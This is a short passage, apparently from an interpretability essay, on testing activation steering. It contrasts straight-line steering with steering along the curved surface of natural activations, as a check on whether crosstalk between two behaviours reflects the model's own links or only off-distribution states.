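Experimenters could also limit steering to activations that ordinary text produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the usual straight-line method with one that moves along the curved surface on which natural activations lie. If crosstalk appears only with the straight-line method, it probably comes from pushing the model into states it never normally reaches. Crosstalk that persists along the curved surface would be much better evidence that the model itself connects the two behaviours.
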